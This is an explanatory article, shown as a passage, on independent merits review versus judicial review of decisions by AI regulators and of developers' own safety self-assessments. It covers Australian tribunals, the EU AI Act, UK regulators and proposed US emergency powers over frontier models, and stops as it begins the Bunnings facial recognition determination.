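# Independent merits review of AI regulators' decisions and developers' safety self-assessments

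## What merits review is and how it differs from judicial review

Merits review is an appeal in which an independent body decides a matter again after an official has decided it. The body may keep the official's decision or replace it with its own. Judicial review is older and narrower. A court considers whether the decision was lawful and fairly made, and if it was, the decision stands even if the judge thinks it unwise. Merits review exists only where a legislature has created it. Australia set up a general tribunal for merits review in 1976, and much of the vocabulary comes from there.

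An invented case illustrates the difference between merits review and judicial review. Suppose a statute forbids a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) from releasing a new model without a regulator's permission, and requires the regulator to consider whether release creates a serious risk of cyberattacks. The regulator tests the model on 40 simulated company networks, and the model breaks into nine without human help. Under the regulator's published guideline, more than five break-ins is a serious risk, so the regulator refuses permission. The developer objects that the regulator tested the model without the filters customers would get and scored some of the nine break-ins too generously. Two months later, the developer has its own result showing that, with better filters, the model breaks into two of 40 networks.

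### From the refusal to a fresh decision

The regulator here is the primary decision-maker, the official or body whose decision is under review. The developer has standing, a right to bring the appeal, because the refusal affects its interests. An Australian review under the Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) would run roughly as follows. The developer applies, and the developer, the regulator and potentially others become parties. The tribunal's president chooses one or more members to hear the case, and they take evidence, hold hearings, perhaps try mediation, and decide. In the meantime, the developer might ask for a stay, an order suspending the regulator's decision until the tribunal has decided the appeal.

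The tribunal can affirm the refusal or vary it, for example by keeping the ban on general release but letting vetted security researchers use the model. It can also set the refusal aside. It can then make a new decision in its place (substitution), such as permission on condition that the filters stay on, or send the matter back for the regulator to decide again (remittal), perhaps with a direction to rerun the test with the filters in place.

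The High Court of Australia explained in *Shi v Migration Agents Registration Authority* (2008) that, under the statute then in force, a decision substituted by the tribunal counted for nearly all purposes as the primary decision-maker's own and normally took effect from the date of the original. Under such a rule, a developer that won on review would hold a permission from the regulator that had refused it. A party can still appeal the tribunal's decision to the Federal Court, but only on a question of law.

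### What a judge would ask about the same refusal

On judicial review, a judge would ask whether the statute gave the regulator power to refuse, whether the regulator let the developer see and answer the test results, whether it considered everything the statute required, and whether a reasonable regulator could have refused on this evidence. Nine networks out of 40 is probably enough evidence for a reasonable regulator to refuse. A judge satisfied on every point would dismiss the case, even if convinced that a conditional release was the better decision.

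If the regulator had kept the results secret until the day it refused, the judge would quash the refusal and send the matter back to the regulator. After hearing from the developer, the regulator could then lawfully refuse again because of the same nine break-ins.

The Regulatory Policy Institute's *Streamlining Regulatory and Competition Appeals*, a submission to a 2013 British government consultation, describes the difference between judicial review and merits review as one between inputs and outputs. Judicial review looks at how a decision was made, so it improves decisions only where bad procedure and bad results go together, as they sometimes do. A regulator that followed faultless procedure but chose a bad threshold would win in court every time. The submission also argues that judicial review should take longer on average to produce a final decision, because a court can block a decision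 but cannot replace it. This claim rests on reasoning rather than data, but it is hard to fault where the regulator has to start again.

### Why Australia gave the job to tribunals

Merits review existed in Australia before it had that name. Hespe (2024), in *Background and history of administrative review*, traces one line of it to the income tax Boards of Appeal of 1922. In 1925 the High Court held those boards invalid because their members were exercising judicial power, which the Constitution reserves for courts. Parliament then renamed them Boards of Review, gave them the tax commissioner's own powers, and treated their decisions as his. The next year the court accepted the new version, which Justice Higgins called "a mere piece of administrative machinery". The whole later system rests on this arrangement, in which the reviewer does the official's job again rather than sitting in judgment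 on the official.

Such bodies multiplied, and by 1967 Gough Whitlam, then in opposition, counted 46 Acts with rights of appeal and 46 categories of boards, tribunals, committees and courts to hear the appeals. The Kerr Committee, a group of lawyers led by Justice John Kerr, reported in 1971 on what to do. It found the law of judicial review technical to the point of absurdity, but its main complaint was that courts generally could not look at the merits, even though review on the merits "is usually what the aggrieved citizen is seeking".

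The committee had a constitutional reason for not giving merits review to judges. Federal courts in Australia may exercise only judicial power, and most administrative decisions involve a discretion whose criteria do not raise an issue that a court can try. One example is whether a risk is serious enough to justify a refusal. A second opinion on such questions had to come from inside the executive, so the committee proposed a court to review legality and a separate "administrative review tribunal" to review merits.

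When Prime Minister McMahon tabled the report of the Commonwealth Administrative Review Committee, he welcomed it but warned that formal review would add materially to the time and cost of government (McMahon, 1971, *Report of the Commonwealth Administrative Review Committee*). Parliament passed the Administrative Appeals Tribunal Act in 1975, and the tribunal opened on 1 July 1976. Some of its members were non-lawyers, whom the government chose for their special knowledge of the subjects that would come before them.

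### The correct or preferable decision

The Act did not tell the tribunal what standard to apply. The Federal Court supplied one in *Drake v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs* (1979). Drake, an American who had lived in Australia for ten years, had received a twelve-month sentence for possessing cannabis, and the minister ordered his deportation. The tribunal affirmed the order. On appeal, two of the judges said that the tribunal had to ask whether the decision was "the correct or preferable one on the material before the Tribunal", and not on the material before the minister. (A tribunal judge had already used "right or preferable" in 1977, as Allars (2013), in *The Nature of Merits Review*, notes.)

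Garry Downes, a former president of the tribunal, explained the phrase "correct or preferable" this way: a decision is correct where only one is open and preferable where a range is available. In the invented case, the number of networks the model broke into has one right answer, but the choice between a refusal, a delay and a conditional permission has several defensible answers, and the tribunal must pick the one it thinks best.

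The court ruled for Drake because the tribunal had relied on the minister's deportation policy without making an independent assessment, and it sent the case back. The tribunal then held that it should generally follow lawful ministerial policy unless there were cogent reasons not to, and affirmed the deportation again. An independent reviewer can therefore give weight to existing policy. The AI regulator's threshold of five would presumably carry some weight too, but a tribunal that applied it without asking whether it made sense for this model would repeat the tribunal's first mistake in *Drake*.

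*Shi* settled what "on the material before the Tribunal" means when time has passed since the original decision. The authority that registers migration agents had cancelled Shi's registration in 2003. In 2005 the tribunal found that he had breached the code of conduct 51 times, but also that he had since worked under supervision for two years with no evidence of new breaches. It replaced the cancellation with a caution on conditions. The authority argued that only the facts of 2003 counted. The High Court of Australia disagreed, because the statutory test was whether Shi *is* a fit and proper person, in the present tense, and the tribunal's task was "to do over again" what the authority had done.

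A reviewer works on an open record if it may consider evidence that the primary decision-maker did not have, and on a closed record if it may not. In the invented case, the statutory test is whether release creates a serious risk, again in the present tense, so the reviewer would admit the developer's new result of two out of 40. It would also admit a report that outsiders had learned to strip the filters off, because fresh evidence can hurt the appellant as well as help. If the regulator had instead found that the developer released a model without permission in March, nothing the developer did in May would be relevant to whether that happened.

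The tribunal is also bound by the legal limits on the regulator. In *Frugtniet v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2019), the financial regulator had banned a man from the credit business, and the law forbade the regulator to consider his old, "spent" convictions. The tribunal considered them when it reviewed the ban. The High Court of Australia held that the tribunal could not, because it had to decide the same question as the regulator under the same constraints. If an AI statute required the regulator to disregard a model's commercial value, the tribunal would have to disregard it too.

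### The new tribunal of 2024

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal lasted 48 years. In March 2022 a Senate committee recommended abolishing it, finding among other things that it had become politicised. That year the Grattan Institute, a think tank, reported that 22% of the tribunal's members had a direct political connection to the government that appointed them, compared with 7% across other federal appointments. Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus announced the abolition in December 2022 and said that the previous government's actions had irreversibly damaged the tribunal's public standing.

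Its successor is the Administrative Review Tribunal, the name the Kerr Committee had proposed in 1971. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Administrative Review Tribunal Commencement Proclamation 2024* (2024) set the starting date as 14 October 2024. In *First day of the Administrative Review Tribunal*, Dreyfus presented merit-based selection of members as a central feature of the change. The Attorney-General's Department's *A new system of federal administrative review* also cites practical reasons, namely backlogs, unstable funding and the need for a single case management system. It confirms that the new tribunal has the same jurisdiction as the old one. The reform changed how members are selected and how the system is run, but not the basic idea of merits review.

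### Between a court and a full rehearing

Some forms of review fall between full merits review and judicial review. Limited merits review confines the reviewer to grounds listed in a statute, or to the material the primary decision-maker had. Australia adopted a version for energy network prices in 2008, and companies learned to exploit it. Some other bodies can review the merits in full, but only on the points the appellant raises.

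| Kind of review | What the reviewer asks | What evidence it sees | What it can order | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial review | Was the decision lawful and fairly made? | Mainly what the regulator had | Quash and send back | Courts; UK Competition Appeal Tribunal on mergers |
| Limited merits review | Did the regulator make an error of a listed kind, and did it matter? | Mainly the regulator's record | Affirm, substitute or remit, as the statute allows | Australian energy appeals from 2008 |
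| Merits review on the appellant's grounds | Was the decision wrong on the points raised? | The record, plus new evidence the reviewer admits | Confirm or remit; often substitute | UK Competition Appeal Tribunal on competition infringements; boards of appeal of EU agencies |
| Full rehearing | What is the correct or preferable decision now? | Anything relevant, usually including later events | Affirm, vary, substitute or remit | Administrative Review Tribunal; close to it, UK First-tier Tribunal on data protection |

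The British and European bodies do not each fit neatly into one row. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist body of lawyers, economists and others, hears merits appeals against findings of anti-competitive conduct, but applies judicial review principles to merger decisions. The First-tier Tribunal hears appeals against decisions by many kinds of official. When the decision comes from the data protection regulator, the tribunal may review any finding of fact and may conclude that the regulator should have used its discretion differently. If it does, it allows the appeal or substitutes another decision the regulator could have made. It heard Clearview AI's appeal over facial recognition, and the Australian tribunal heard one by the retailer Bunnings.

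EU boards of appeal sit inside the agencies whose decisions they review, but their members act independently. The board at the European Chemicals Agency can exercise any power the agency has or send the case back to it. The joint board for the EU's financial supervisory authorities can only confirm a decision or send it back. Ireland's Aviation Appeals Panel also had to send decisions back rather than change them itself. The Regulatory Policy Institute offers it as a model for people who want the merits reviewed but are uneasy about amateurs overruling a specialist regulator, a concern that will be common with AI.

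In the invented case, a limited merits reviewer confined to factual errors and a closed record would not see the new result of two out of 40. It would ask whether the regulator miscounted. If three of the nine break-ins should not have counted, six remain, which is still above five, so the refusal stands. If four should not have counted, five remain and the refusal loses its basis under the guideline. A reviewer limited to the appellant's grounds could also hear argument about the missing filters, if the developer raised it, and might admit the new test. Only a full rehearing would address the question most people would start with, which is whether the model should be released and on what terms.

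### Why nobody can appeal a self-assessment

In practice, much of the judgment about an AI model's safety comes from the company that built it rather than from a regulator. A self-assessment is a developer's own finding on the risk, legal category or safety of its system. Developers often make these findings under a safety framework, which is their published set of rules on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold.

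In a second version of the example, there is no licensing statute. The developer runs the 40-network test itself, counts nine break-ins, notes that its own framework sets the threshold at ten, and releases the model. A hospital that fears an attack thinks the release is reckless and wants somebody independent to decide again.

The Australian tribunal can review only decisions that an Act or instrument opens to review, and no such provision covers the developer's conclusion. This is so although the definition of a decision is broad and includes giving or refusing a permission, imposing a condition, and "doing or refusing to do any other act or thing". Judicial review under the main federal statute, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, is unavailable for a similar reason. The Act, in the text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2023), applies to decisions "of an administrative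 character" made under an enactment, and a safety framework is company policy, not an enactment.

This problem goes a little deeper than drafting. Merits review gives the reviewer the first decision-maker's statutory powers, and a company that releases its own software is not using any. In *Shi*, Justice Kiefel said that the decision, and the statutory question it answers, mark the boundaries of the review. Here the company wrote both the question and the pass mark. A tribunal could check the company's result against that pass mark, but it would have no legal standard for saying that the pass mark was wrong.

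A legislature could require a regulator to accept or reject each self-assessment against a test written into law, and make that acceptance reviewable. The hospital would then have a decision to challenge, but it would still have to show that it had standing.

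## Which decisions about AI systems can be appealed, and to whom

Only a decision by an official can be appealed. Under AI laws and bills, officials can classify a model as risky, order a company to change or withdraw it, block its release, fine the company, or license the organisations that inspect it. Who reviews each decision depends on the country, and often on which regulator made it. In the EU, and under a leading bill in the US Congress, a court can set the size of a fine itself, but it can only check whether an order to take a model off the market is legal. British and Australian law sometimes allows much deeper review of such orders.

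### The European Union: classifying a model

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and include the models behind chatbots. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

The Commission's main classification decision is whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". If it does, the provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise.

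Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, and can argue with the notification that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria that include benchmark results and numbers of users. The provider of a model designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again six months later.

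Neither procedure is merits review, because the Commission itself decides. A request for reassessment must also give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation, so a provider cannot use it to argue that the original designation was wrong.

A provider with that argument has to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg, to annul the decision. The grounds for annulment in the EU treaties are lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the treaties or of other law, and misuse of powers. If the provider wins, the court annuls the designation but cannot make a new one itself, so the Commission decides whether to do that.

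Courts can still examine the evidence closely in this kind of review. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice, the higher of the two courts, held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it can support the conclusion. If the courts treat AI models as they treat mergers, the outcome will depend largely on what the parties dispute. Under the Act's criteria, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. The court would probably annul a designation that rested on a count of 12,000 if the true number was 8,000, but it would probably accept the Commission's judgment about how much weight a good benchmark score deserves.

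### Why the EU reviews fines more deeply than bans

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also gives the Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes the General Court and the Court of Justice, "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, so the judges may cancel, reduce or increase it.

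Suppose the Commission fines a provider €300 million for refusing to let evaluators test a model, and separately requires it to withdraw the model from the EU market under Article 93. The provider challenges both decisions. The judges can lower the fine to €200 million if they think that amount is right, even if €300 million was lawful. They can annul the withdrawal if it was disproportionate, since proportionality is a rule of EU law, but they cannot replace it with a measure they think is better, such as a filter on the model. After an annulment, the Commission chooses what to do next.

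The difference comes from the treaties. Article 261 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets EU legislation give the court unlimited jurisdiction over penalties, but the treaties have no equivalent for other measures. The Court of Justice has read this strictly, holding in *Galp Energía España* (2016), a cartel case, that unlimited jurisdiction covers only the amount of the fine and does not let judges alter the findings that make up the infringement. Human rights law also supports treating fines differently. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Menarini v Italy* (2011) that when an administrative body imposes a punitive fine, a court with full jurisdiction must be able to review it.

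The court's review of the fine is close to merits review but not to a full rehearing, because the court generally considers only the points the company raises. The court can also increase the fine, which gives a company some reason to think before appealing.

This arrangement is a little odd from a safety point of view, because the measure with the larger consequences gets the shallower review. A provider with billions in revenue may care far more about losing the European market than about €300 million, and the public may care far more about whether the model is available.

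### National authorities and certifiers in the EU

For other AI systems, the reviewer is usually a national court. A national authority that finds that a system presents a risk can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Under EU market surveillance law, the authority must state its grounds, tell the company what remedies exist and normally give it at least ten working days to respond before acting. Fines under Article 99 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI. The Article requires "effective judicial remedies" but leaves the details to each country, and in some legal systems a court imposes the fine itself.

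This means that the depth of review can vary across the EU for the same product. One country's judges may be able to recalculate a fine, while another's may only check that it was lawful. (Many companies decide for themselves whether their system counts as high-risk at all, so a dispute reaches an authority only if the authority disagrees.)

Some high-risk systems also need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products against EU rules. Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, including those on certificates. It does not specify who should hear the appeal, whether that person must be independent of the body, or whether the appeal must cover the merits, so a review by a second engineer at the same body might be enough. If a national authority withdraws a notified body's own approval, the body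 depends on remedies in national law.

### Britain: two regulators, two depths of review

In Britain the depth of review can depend on which regulator takes up a case first. In early 2026 the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, which enforces online safety law, opened investigations over sexualised images that people had made with xAI's chatbot, Grok.

If the Information Commissioner issues an enforcement notice or a fine, the company can appeal on the merits to the First-tier Tribunal under the Data Protection Act 2018. If Ofcom finds a breach, the company can appeal to the Upper Tribunal under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Upper Tribunal must apply the principles a court would apply on judicial review, and it can either dismiss the appeal or quash the decision and send it back to Ofcom.

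Suppose each regulator fined a company £10 million over the same chatbot, and any figure between £5 million and £12 million would be defensible. The First-tier Tribunal could decide that £6 million was right and reduce the data protection fine to that amount, but the Upper Tribunal would have to leave Ofcom's fine unchanged. The weaker appeal also applies to the regulator with the larger maximum fine. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, compared with 4% for the most serious data protection breaches.

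Parliament wrote the two statutes separately, and nothing about chatbots explains the difference between them. Parliament had already moved Ofcom's telecoms appeals from merits review to judicial review principles in 2017. If a government gave AI powers to existing regulators, their different appeal rules would apply to those powers too, unless it wrote a new appeal clause.

### Australia: appeals through existing regulators

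The Administrative Review Tribunal hears AI disputes that arise under statutes that already let it review decisions. Three of these statutes matter most for AI.

Under the Privacy Act 1988, the privacy regulator can determine that a company broke the law and order it to stop. The tribunal can review that determination, and Bunnings sought review of a determination about its use of facial recognition. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner can order the removal of intimate images, including deepfakes and other altered images, and the tribunal can review the removal notice. If the medicines regulator refuses to register a company's diagnostic software under the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, the company can ask the minister to reconsider and then apply to the tribunal.

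In each of these cases the tribunal re-decides the order itself, which the EU courts cannot do. It could let Bunnings keep its cameras but require it to change its signs, or accept a diagnostic tool for only some hospitals, provided the regulator had the power to do so.

The privacy and online safety regulators cannot impose large fines themselves. They have to ask a court for a civil penalty, and the court decides both whether the company broke the law and how much it should pay. Merits review doesn't apply to these fines because a judge sets them, not an official.

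### The United States: ordinary court review

The US has no general merits tribunal. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a company challenges a federal agency's decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The court sets aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". In practice, the agency must have considered the relevant evidence and given a reasoned explanation.

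In *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges reviewing an agency's decision must use independent judgment about what a statute means. For the previous forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The ruling did not change how courts treat an agency's findings of fact. Congress can also still deliberately give an agency discretion, in which case the court checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion.

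Suppose a statute lets the government stop a model that poses an "impending" catastrophe. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide afresh whether a harm expected in six months counts as impending, because that depends on what the word means. Whether the test results show that the harm is likely within six months is a question of fact and prediction, so the judge would generally defer to the government on it. An AI company therefore has a better chance of winning if it can turn a technical disagreement into one about the statute's wording.

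Some decisions are exempt even from this review. In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from the public because the Department of Commerce had put them under export controls. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and that a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued. Commerce rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's review provisions. If the controls rested on that statute, a challenger would have had to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that it reasoned badly.

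*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for legislation by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the administration as regularly preventing frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. A decision is difficult to review on the merits, or even for legality, if nobody knows what test the official applied.

### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would replace improvised blocking with a statutory procedure. Trahan outlined a revision on 19 November that would let more protective state laws survive, but no full text had followed by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July bill is therefore the latest full text.

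Section 8 of that text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. In the last section's invented case, nine break-ins on 40 simulated networks were enough for a refusal, but they would be weak evidence for an emergency order.

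The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too imminent. It then has ten days to apply for a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the application and show the developer all the information behind the order, and has the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports it.

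A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer applies for a hearing on the day it receives the order, the limit falls to 37 days, since the ruling is due by day 30 and the order lapses a week after the ruling. To keep the model blocked longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before the provisional one runs out. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

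The hearing has several features of merits review. The government has to justify its decision again, and the developer sees the evidence. But the Secretary decides the outcome and may appoint the officer who conducts the hearing, so it is a reconsideration by the primary decision-maker. A later application to rescind the order is also reconsidered by the Secretary, who must answer it within 14 days.

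Independent review comes only after a final order. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. has exclusive jurisdiction, and it can set aside the order only if the order is "arbitrary or capricious" or breaks the law. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it. A party can appeal the court's decision to the D.C. Circuit. Before a final order, a court can review a provisional order only on a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore spend six weeks under a provisional order before a judge looked at the evidence.

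Under the bill, the Attorney General would have to sue for fines, of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the reporting rules and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. The court would therefore decide the penalty. But it could not reconsider whether a final order was valid, so a company that ignored an order could not wait to be sued and then argue that the model was safe.

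Classifying AI models produces almost no decisions to appeal. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a bill that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and lets a new Under Secretary raise that threshold by rule. A developer can dispute the operation count, but no official designates its model as dangerous. The Under Secretary would also license independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check the largest developers. The bill's section on these organisations gives them no appeal if they are refused a licence, although regulations could add one, and ordinary court review would probably be available.

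### Other American proposals

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties, "due process" and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but it names no reviewing court or tribunal. Due process could mean anything from a letter before the order to a full rehearing after it, so the statutory text will matter a good deal.

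The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, after it consults Commerce and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Few companies would risk that penalty to test whether an order was lawful, so the quality of the formal review route matters more.

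The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline, in which case there would be no reasoned decision to review. If the agency did recommend changes, its reasons may be classified.

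California may act as well. In November the state's Government Operations Agency recommended a power to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises the plan from an Anadolu Agency report. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. If that becomes a legal requirement, court review would come closer to the merits than it does under the federal standard, because a judge would have to consider whether a milder order would have worked. The recommendations are not binding and would need the state legislature's approval.

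### Deciding first or persuading a court first

All these emergency powers let the government block a model and defend the decision later. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under this draft the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block the model. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which is separate from this court requirement.

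The two arrangements can give opposite results on the same evidence. Suppose half the government's experts think a model could soon help someone cause a billion-dollar cyberattack, and half think the safeguards will hold. If the Secretary of Commerce decides first and blocks the model, a court will probably uphold the order, because a reasonable official could believe the first group. If the government instead has to persuade a judge that the risk is more likely than not, it will probably lose, because the judge has no reason to prefer the first group.

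Merger control offers two models of independent review, though the stakes differ from those in AI regulation. Britain's competition authority can prohibit a merger itself, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal reviews the prohibition on judicial review principles. The American competition agencies generally have to go to a federal court to stop a merger from closing. The American system gives the company a fuller independent hearing, and officials have to prepare a case that can survive a trial before they can stop the merger.

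Going to court first gives the developer more than ordinary judicial review would, since a judge decides the question afresh instead of checking somebody else's answer. In that respect it resembles merits review, but it works in only one direction. If officials decide not to bring a case, there is no hearing, and the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v Chaney* (1985) that an agency's decision not to enforce is presumptively unreviewable. (The FRONTIER Act does not solve this either, since nothing in section 8 obliges the Secretary to issue an order.)

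Critics mainly object that a court takes time and that a dangerous model may spread in the meantime. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. The comparison with today is right in practice, because Commerce got two models withdrawn in June without first winning a case. But the legal basis for that action was disputed, and the FRONTIER Act would also end such improvisation by making Section 8 the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The main difference between the two bills is who has to be convinced before a model is stopped.

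Anthropic's public position has since changed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that includes independent safety tests and government authority to block models deemed unsafe. That seems closer to letting officials decide first, but an appeal clause would determine how much power they had in practice.

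ARI's blueprint combines the two approaches. A senior official's emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during an expedited court review, but would lapse after a fixed period if there was no ruling. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. The government could therefore act within hours but would have to bring the case itself within three days, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a developer might wait six weeks for a court.

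This seems the best of the three designs for a real emergency, although "substantial evidence" is a weaker test than it sounds. In American administrative law it usually means evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, so a court using that meaning would still uphold the order in the case of the divided experts. Outside emergencies, ARI wants the government to make the final decision on whether a developer has met its obligations, which leaves little room for an independent tribunal.

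| Decision | Who reviews it | How deeply |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk designation, or withdrawal of a general-purpose model | General Court | Legality, including whether the evidence supports the decision |
| EU fine on a general-purpose model provider | General Court | Can cancel, reduce or increase the amount |
| EU national order or fine | National courts | Depends on the country |
| EU notified body's certificate decision | An appeal procedure | The Act sets no depth |
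| UK data protection notice or fine | First-tier Tribunal | Merits; can substitute |
| UK online safety decision or fine | Upper Tribunal | Judicial review principles |
| Australian privacy determination | Administrative Review Tribunal | Full rehearing |
| FRONTIER Act final order (proposed) | D.C. federal district court | Arbitrary or capricious |
| ARI emergency order (proposed) | A court, at the government's request | Substantial evidence of severe harm |
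| Block under Anthropic's draft (proposed) | A court, before the block | Government must prove the risk |

### Which of these decisions suit merits review

The differences between these systems owe a lot to history and politics. Australia has tried to decide on principle which decisions should be open to merits review. In 1999 the Administrative Review Council, which advises the Australian government on review, published a guide called *What decisions should be subject to merits review?* Its starting point is that people should be able to get merits review of any administrative decision likely to affect their interests, and it then sets out exceptions.

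Two kinds of decision are by nature unsuitable for merits review: those that apply to everybody, as legislation does, and those that follow automatically from certain facts, leaving the official no choice. The guide also lists circumstances that may justify excluding a decision from review, such as when it is a preliminary step, a decision to start court proceedings, or a policy decision of the highest political importance. Under the guide, the primary decision-maker's expertise is not a sufficient reason for exclusion. This matters for AI because regulators are likely to object to review on that ground.

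A fine easily qualifies for merits review because it falls on one company, for conduct that a tribunal can examine, and somebody has to choose the amount. Where a regulator imposes the fine itself, as the European Commission does, the guide would support full review of both the breach and the sum, which goes further than Article 101. Where the regulator has to sue for the penalty, the decision to sue would fall within an exception, because the court will hear the whole case anyway.

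Whether a model's designation should be open to merits review depends on how the legislature wrote the test. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model automatically becomes a frontier model when its training passes 10^26 operations, so a tribunal would have nothing to weigh, although there should still be a way to correct a wrong count. When the European Commission designates a model below the compute threshold, it is judging that particular model's capabilities and reach, and the designation is expensive for the company that makes it. On the council's criteria, this decision is a strong candidate for merits review, which EU law does not provide. The Commission could reply that deciding which models threaten society is high policy. That would be a fair description of choosing the criteria, but less so of applying them to one model.

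General safety standards are not suited to merits review. Suppose a regulator bans the release of any model that breaks into more than five of 40 test networks. The rule applies to every developer, so a tribunal that raised the limit to eight at one company's request would be changing the law for competitors it had not heard from. In Australia, a developer that objected to the rule could challenge its legality in court or, if the rule was a disallowable instrument, try to persuade either house of Parliament to disallow it. Once the regulator applied the rule to a particular model, the tribunal could review that decision and decide, for example, whether the model had actually broken into a sixth network.

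## How a tribunal re-decides a case: Bunnings and Clearview AI

The clearest examples of merits review of an AI system involve facial recognition. Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware retailer, scanned the faces of people entering its stores to spot known offenders. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet so that police could search them by face. Privacy regulators ruled against both companies, and both appealed.

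Bunnings is the better example of how merits review works, because the tribunal reviewed everything the regulator had decided and changed one part of it. The arguments over Clearview have mostly been about whether the regulator had any power over the company.

### Scanning faces in 62 stores

Bunnings tried the system in one store from 6 November 2018, expanded it to 62 stores in New South Wales and Victoria from January 2019, and stopped using it on 30 November 2021, according to Inside Retail's *Tribunal partially overturns ruling on Bunnings privacy breach*. (The privacy regulator counts 63 stores.)

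Bunnings kept a watchlist of people who had engaged in violence, threats, organised retail crime, refund fraud or serious theft, or whom it reasonably suspected of doing so. Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology* puts the list at a few hundred people, with images from Bunnings' own cameras and from state police.

Cameras captured the face of everyone who came in. Software turned each face into a vector set, which is a string of numbers, and compared it with those of people on the watchlist. A match sent an alert to an employee, who compared the two images by eye and, if confident, told the security guards and the store manager. If nothing matched, the system deleted the customer's data, on average 4.17 milliseconds after the footage entered the system, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds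 Bunnings use of facial recognition technology*. This data existed only in a local server's temporary memory and never reached its hard drive.

### The Commissioner's determination

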